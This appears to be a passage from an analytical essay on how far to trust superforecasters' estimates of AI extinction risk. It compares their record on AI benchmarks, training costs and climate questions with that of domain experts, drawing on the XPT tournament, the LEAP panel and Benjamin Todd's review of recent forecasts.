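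Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" because forecasters in its tournaments predict whether events will happen but not how bad they will be. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the research never aimed to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organisers picked questions about events that experts gave between a 10% and a 90% chance. Superforecasters proved their skill on those questions. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero" as events become rarer, and they admit that nobody knows how quickly.

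This is a good defence of the tournaments, but it weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters on extinction. An estimate of 0.38% is about 1/26 of the lowest probability in the range where they proved their skill. Someone can accept everything Tetlock says about their record and still give their extinction estimates little weight, without relying on the COVID-19 forecasts.

The defence is weaker for the pandemic forecast. The panel's 3% was also below 10%, but the organisers' range referred to how likely the question setters thought events were, so a forecaster can't put a question out of range by giving a low answer. By 12 March, extrapolating the recent growth rate gave a total of more than 200,000. The question also had a clear answer within eight weeks of opening, which made it much more like a tournament question than a question about extinction is.

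Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that skill at judging whether a quantity will pass a threshold gives no information about the harm beyond it. If K is the threshold and Pₓ is the chance of exceeding x, the expected harm from cases above K is

G = K·P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, integrating from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability times the harm at the threshold, and the second adds the expected harm beyond it. For the fat tail described earlier, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1. The second term is half as large as the first when α is 3, ten times as large when α is 1.1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. A perfect forecast of whether a pandemic will kill a million people could therefore leave out nearly all of the expected deaths.

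This objection is powerful for pandemics and wars, but much less so for extinction. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so if K is the whole population, the second term disappears. The probability of the event is then exactly what a decision-maker needs, at least if we count only the people living at the time. That probability still has to be estimated. Taleb's preferred tool, extreme value theory, estimates the shape of the tail from past extremes, and there are no past AI extinctions to use as data.

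### When to defer

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Lifland and others, argued in 2026 that superforecasters' views on AI should barely change anyone's mind. He gave four main reasons for deferring to someone:

- They have a good record in the exact subject.
- Their field selects strongly for true beliefs, as mathematics does because mathematicians can check one another's proofs.
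- They regularly make sound arguments that change your mind, so you can trust them on the points you can't follow.
- They are much more intelligent than you and probably honest.

Larsen thought superforecasters failed all four. He cited their forecasts of AI benchmarks, which had been too low, and said the superforecasters he had met were reasonable people who knew little about AI. They tended to argue from the low rate at which new technologies have caused extinction.

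He didn't use COVID-19, and his first test would make it hard to use. If a good record on geopolitics is weak evidence of how well superforecasters will forecast AI because the subject is different, so is a bad forecast about a virus. A critic who counts the pandemic against superforecasters also has to count their successes elsewhere in their favor.

One commenter in the thread argued that nobody passes the first test, because AI risk depends on what AI can do, how it is regulated and how quickly businesses adopt it, and no one has a proven record of forecasting all three. The commenter suggested starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards the views of people who had forecast AI better. How far to move would depend on which questions those people got right, since success at forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to forecasting the risk of extinction.

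The same commenter called part of Larsen's reasoning circular, because Larsen rejected the superforecasters' arguments for conflicting with his own view of AI, which was the point in dispute. Larsen admitted relying on his own view but denied that this was circular, saying that checking people's arguments is a proper way to decide whether to trust them. He thought the real disagreement was about the base rate, and that AI was more like a new species than an ordinary technology.

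Larsen is right that we have to use our own judgment to choose whom to trust. But our judgment favours people who already agree with us, so appealing to it can't do much to persuade someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology. Past accuracy is a fairer test, because both sides can check the same results. Readers can also judge the superforecasters' reasoning, since Good Judgment has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

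### Whose probability to use

Anyone who rejects the superforecasters' estimate still needs another. Tetlock and colleagues argue that a policy of precaution always relies on an unstated judgment of probability. Without one, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues partly accept this, since they dismiss some risk claims as frivolous and reserve precaution for threats that can multiply through a whole system. Applying their rule to AI still requires judging whether AI is such a threat.

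The obvious alternative is to use the AI experts' estimate of 3%, but they have no record of forecasting extinction either. They may also have been unrepresentative of their field. The effective altruism movement has taken a strong interest in AI risk, and 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also saw a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and this may have pulled the experts' answers towards that figure. The way a question is presented can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. The general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed how they asked the question.

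De Neufville suggested breaking a rare risk into steps that are easier to judge. Carlsmith did this for AI. His first four steps, with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, give about a 14% chance that AI systems seeking power cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The method shows where people disagree, but it's sensitive to small errors. Raising each probability by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%.

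Forecasters could also test their skill on rare events that resolve soon. Suppose they gave each of 100 unrelated events a 0.38% chance. The probability that at least one would happen is about 32% if they were right, but about 95% if the true chance of each was 3%. A few hundred such questions would reveal a lot about who can judge small probabilities, though skill with ordinary rare events might not carry over to AI.

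Until someone runs that test, how far to defer makes a large practical difference. If a person who would put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% on their own averages the log odds of that estimate and the superforecasters' 0.38% with equal weights, they get 2%. If they give the superforecasters a tenth of the weight, they get about 7%.

Even deferring fully to the superforecasters wouldn't mean ignoring AI. When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share.

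## How superforecasters have done on AI itself

The tournament's extinction forecasts run to 2100, but participants also forecast how well AI would score on particular tests and how much companies would spend to train it. Several of those questions have now resolved.

### The tournament's AI questions

The XPT's 169 participants went through four stages, making individual forecasts and then revising them as they exchanged arguments in teams. Each team wrote up its reasoning, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

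In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the organisers graded the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

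| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035. They expected a wait of about thirteen years, and it took less than three.

Questions about when something will happen resolve early only if it happens early, so the first ones to resolve tend to make forecasters' predicted dates look too late. Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem. In one of them, forecasters predicted the computing cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024.

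The superforecasters' median answer was $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared this with estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found that the forecast was already too low in 2023. One rough estimate put the cost of GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March, at $60 million. The median answer among the tournament's experts from all fields was $65 million.

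The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts implied that spending would double only once every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050:

$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million

Spending had recently been doubling about every six months, which would produce the same growth in roughly a year and a half. It couldn't have kept that pace until 2050, because it would have exceeded the world economy within about eleven years. The superforecasters were right to expect a slowdown, but they allowed for very little growth before it.

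Many participants started from the current training cost and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size.

The superforecasters also expected computing to be more expensive than it was. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy was outside their 90% range. Hadshar noted that some participants had taken their base rates from outdated figures, and so predicted future prices higher than those already available. The error came from the old data rather than from using base rates.

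### The record over all questions

The experts gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. They had no such advantage over all 38 questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

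The climate questions help explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but no better overall. On two of them, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

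The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology, which turned out to be right about AI but not about hydrogen. A couple of climate questions can't establish this, but they are a reason to doubt that knowledge of AI explains the whole difference.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so predicting more of the same worked well. This supports David Manheim's view that staying close to the base rate is usually right. It also means good overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well someone will do on the few questions where things change fast. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat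 extending the trend.

Some participants had a low opinion of the XPT. One wrote that the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster when they weren't really one, and that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. If these problems were common, the tournament is weaker evidence about Good Judgment's paid panel.

### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

The XPT's participants had to forecast AI progress before ChatGPT was released, a disadvantage that forecasters since 2025 haven't had. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than there was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. It tended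 to take six to 18 months for them to achieve what they had promised in six.

Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

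| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
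| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters | None by now | None by now |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most people's, and his forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average superforecaster's. The typical superforecaster therefore missed by even more than he did.

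Todd's review is also biased towards finding forecasts that were too low. Scores and revenue had mostly been rising, so by July they could already have passed a December forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high couldn't be ruled out until the end of the year. He thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. But his end-of-2026 forecast for the programming score was clearly too low, because the score had passed it a year early.

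These errors were avoidable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked respondents to forecast AI scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents forecast 60% on simple computer tasks, but the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026. People who followed AI closely could sometimes predict the pace of progress a year ahead, though even their forecasts were mostly too low.

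### Similarities to the 2020 miss

The forecasters expected too little growth for both COVID-19 and AI. The cause is clearer for AI because the tournament's participants wrote down their reasons. Some forecast training costs by applying a modest multiplier to the current figure, which was a poor method for something that was doubling every six months.

Todd says he made a related mistake in interpreting low scores on hard tests. Scores on these tests often follow an S-shaped curve, which is close to exponential while the scores are low, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He had also doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate.

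The superforecasters were also too confident, at least about the Olympiad. Their 2.3% would get a log penalty of 3.8, slightly worse than the 3.5 for the COVID-19 panel's 3%. Their other AI forecasts look more reasonable one at a time, since outcomes with a 7% or 20% chance do happen, but all four happening together is harder to explain. If the questions had been independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The questions weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models would raise all the scores at once. Even so, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 1 in 43 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 12 by the experts'.

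XPT participants had months to revise their forecasts but hardly did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more when it would take longer to prove them wrong. The experts' initial forecasts of training costs were much higher than the superforecasters' and more accurate, but after discussion the experts lowered theirs by more than the superforecasters raised theirs.

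Peter McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, when the main disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful. That may partly explain why so few people changed their forecasts. The participants also received no news comparable to the WHO's daily counts, so their failure to update is less striking than the COVID-19 panel's in early March 2020.

The LEAP forecasts are more troubling because superforecasters had seen GPT-4 and AI's gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by August 2025 and still expected slower progress than the experts did. They may not have been the same people who took part in 2022, so this doesn't show that any individual refused to learn. But it suggests that the group still tended to guess low after three years of surprises.

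### Forecasting capability and forecasting risk

One defence of the superforecasters is that test scores are not real-world effects, and Todd's figures give this some support. Their forecasts were far too low for test scores, somewhat too low for revenue and use at work, and right so far for GDP and employment. Businesses take time to adopt new tools, and forecasters seem to have judged that delay better than they judged the tools. This is a reason to trust their economic forecasts for the next few years, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of extinction, because an AI system could become dangerous before AI has had much effect on GDP.

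AI experts have made large errors too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Errors this large are a good reason to be wary of the experts' forecasts, but they do little to support deferring to superforecasters instead, because that choice depends on which group has been less wrong about AI.

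But being less wrong about the pace of AI doesn't make someone a better judge of its dangers. Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, and few people would let them decide how dangerous their own products are. They know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they also profit when people expect rapid progress. When progress is rapid, both that knowledge and that incentive would make their forecasts look good.

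The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But most of those questions weren't about AI test scores, so this comparison could easily miss a link between underestimating AI and underestimating its dangers.

The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, and a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if it did. If they raised the 13% to 90% because of the recent record and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk would be about 0.9%. That is more than double the 0.38% they gave in the tournament, but still less than a third of the AI experts' 3%. Raising it to 3% would require evidence that they are wrong about what happens after AGI arrives, and no resolved question has tested that.

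Their long-range answers weren't very careful, either. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any such year before 2070 also comes before 2100. The experts' answers were even less consistent, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Differences of a percentage point or two between such forecasts may not mean much.

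The best argument for still listening to superforecasters is that AI risk isn't only technical. One participant in an online discussion of the XPT argued that extinction by AI would require some kind of struggle with humanity, so forecasting it is partly a geopolitical problem. Whether governments will regulate AI and whether armies could resist it are closer to the questions that earned superforecasters their reputation.

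Superforecasters still seem to be good at predicting institutions. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, its superforecasters were certain in September 2025 that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while markets put the chance in the low 90s. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, investors increasingly expected the Fed to stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Fed raised rates again. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose the examples, and being at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only about 0.01. But the 2023 case does show that reluctance to update can help, although it makes forecasts worse when the news is about a trend that continues.

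AI systems may soon offer this kind of judgment too. In February 2026, LEAP asked its members when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary of the answers was less nuanced than the full report. By July the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several systems match superforecasters on the test.

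The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, so they would gain almost no credit for being right.
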